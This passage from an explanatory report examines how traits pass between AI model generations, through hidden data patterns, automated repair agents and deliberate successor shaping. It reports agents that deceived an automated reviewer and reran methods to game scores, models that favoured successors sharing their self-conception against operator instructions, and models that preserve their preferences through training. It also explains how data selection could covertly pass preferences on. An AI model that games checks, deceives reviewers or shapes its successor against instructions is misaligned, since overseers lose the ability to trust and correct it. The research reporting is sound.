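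The scale of commercial training is therefore a concern, because developers have much more data than these researchers. If an earlier model wrote a lot of that data, full training might not protect the later model. Nobody has shown that this happens in practice, and commercial data is much more varied than lists of numbers.

### Inherited repairs

The same channels can improve a successor. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could correct ten known faults in other models, including deception and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken beliefs).

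Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time in small open models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. Once an automated monitor approved the code, the agent had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. A separate program then scored the result. The agents shared their findings and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

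The rules prohibited distillation from Claude or any other stronger model, so the small models could not imitate a better-behaved one. Most methods used the small model's own answers as raw material. For all ten faults, the leading method improved results on a test that the agents never saw, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents passed on a way of training, which would also work on a successor that started from new random parameters.

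Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could only create training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had a set of about 2,400 examples that raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The scores are close, but Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, which covers only the ten faults.

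Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive long further training. They point out that agents can't work on a fault that nobody has a test for, and that correcting one fault can make another worse. The monitor that approved each method also ran on Claude, so it may have had the same blind spots as the agents. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had earlier reported similar repairs by another agent, for faults including sycophancy and political bias.

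### What would weaken or strengthen inheritance

In a simple model of these influences, each generation keeps a fraction r of the previous one's bias, and its own training adds an amount b. If r is below 1, the bias settles at b/(1 − r), which is 2b when r is 0.5 and 10b when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the bias grows without limit. OpenAI reduced b by removing the reward for goblins, and r by filtering the data.

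Starting from a new base model also lowers r for traits that pass only through hidden patterns. It helps much less with traits that an earlier model expresses in readable text, rewards in later models, or builds into tests, because these routes don't depend on shared parameters. It also doesn't prevent traits from passing between releases that a developer trains from the same base model.

Filtering works on faults that developers can name and recognise. The number experiments show its limits, since a reader would find no reference to owls in the lists. Testing the teacher first is not a complete safeguard either, because a teacher's behaviour is only a rough guide to what it passes on. Tang and colleagues used documents to teach a model to prefer bears, then rewrote the documents from the third person to the first. This strengthened the teacher's own preference but weakened the one it passed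 on.

Human review could catch bad training code, badly designed rewards and visible faults in the data, but it becomes less thorough as AI output grows. Chen and colleagues' agents alone produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them.

Developers could also increase inheritance on purpose. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposes that an existing model rewrite the training data so that a new model absorbs good values along with its knowledge. In one version, the new model receives all its data from the existing one. Even if the new model's parameters started out random, any flaws in the existing model's values could spread through everything it learned.

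The fresh-start version seems too strong as a description of current practice. A new base model does block most of the hidden transfer seen so far, but developers who keep using earlier models as writers and judges bring back some of those models' influence.

### Accidental and deliberate inheritance

No model in the above cases of inherited flaws was trying to shape another. OpenAI's models did not need to predict that their mentions of goblins would end up in training data, and the teacher model that preferred owls was only continuing lists of numbers. Many controlled experiments and at least one commercial case provide good evidence that traits can be passed on by accident.

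There is much less evidence of a system deliberately shaping its successor. The most direct comes from *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), an experiment on models with different ideas of what they are. One variant's self-conception, for example, ruled out any successor being another self. In one scenario, the successor's objective was already fixed, and the model chose how much of the training data would teach each self-conception. Of the responses that increased any self-conception's share, 74% to 99% increased the share of the model's own. Models that could regard a successor as a continuation of themselves also made it one about half the time, against the operator's instructions.

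The models made these choices in constructed scenarios, and their self-conceptions were part of the experiment. The choices suggest that a model may favour a successor like itself when someone gives it the choice, but there seems to be no confirmed public case of a model doing so while helping to build a real successor. Models that act to keep their own preferences through training provide related evidence, but they are protecting themselves rather than designing a successor.

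Chen and colleagues' agents were in a better position to shape another model because their task was to train one. The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer, for instance by disguising a forbidden plan. The apparent aim was a higher score rather than a successor with particular goals, but an AI trying to pass on its goals would also need to deceive reviewers about how it was training another model.

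A model might not even have to write training data to pass a preference on to its successor. Feng and colleagues also studied logit-linear selection, which starts with an existing collection of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. Researchers measure how much an instruction such as "you love owls" would shift a model towards the preferred answer in each pair, keep the pairs with the largest shift, and train a student on those. The student can acquire the preference from these existing answers. In these experiments people chose the preference and ran the selection, but a model that controlled its successor's training data could in principle use the same method.
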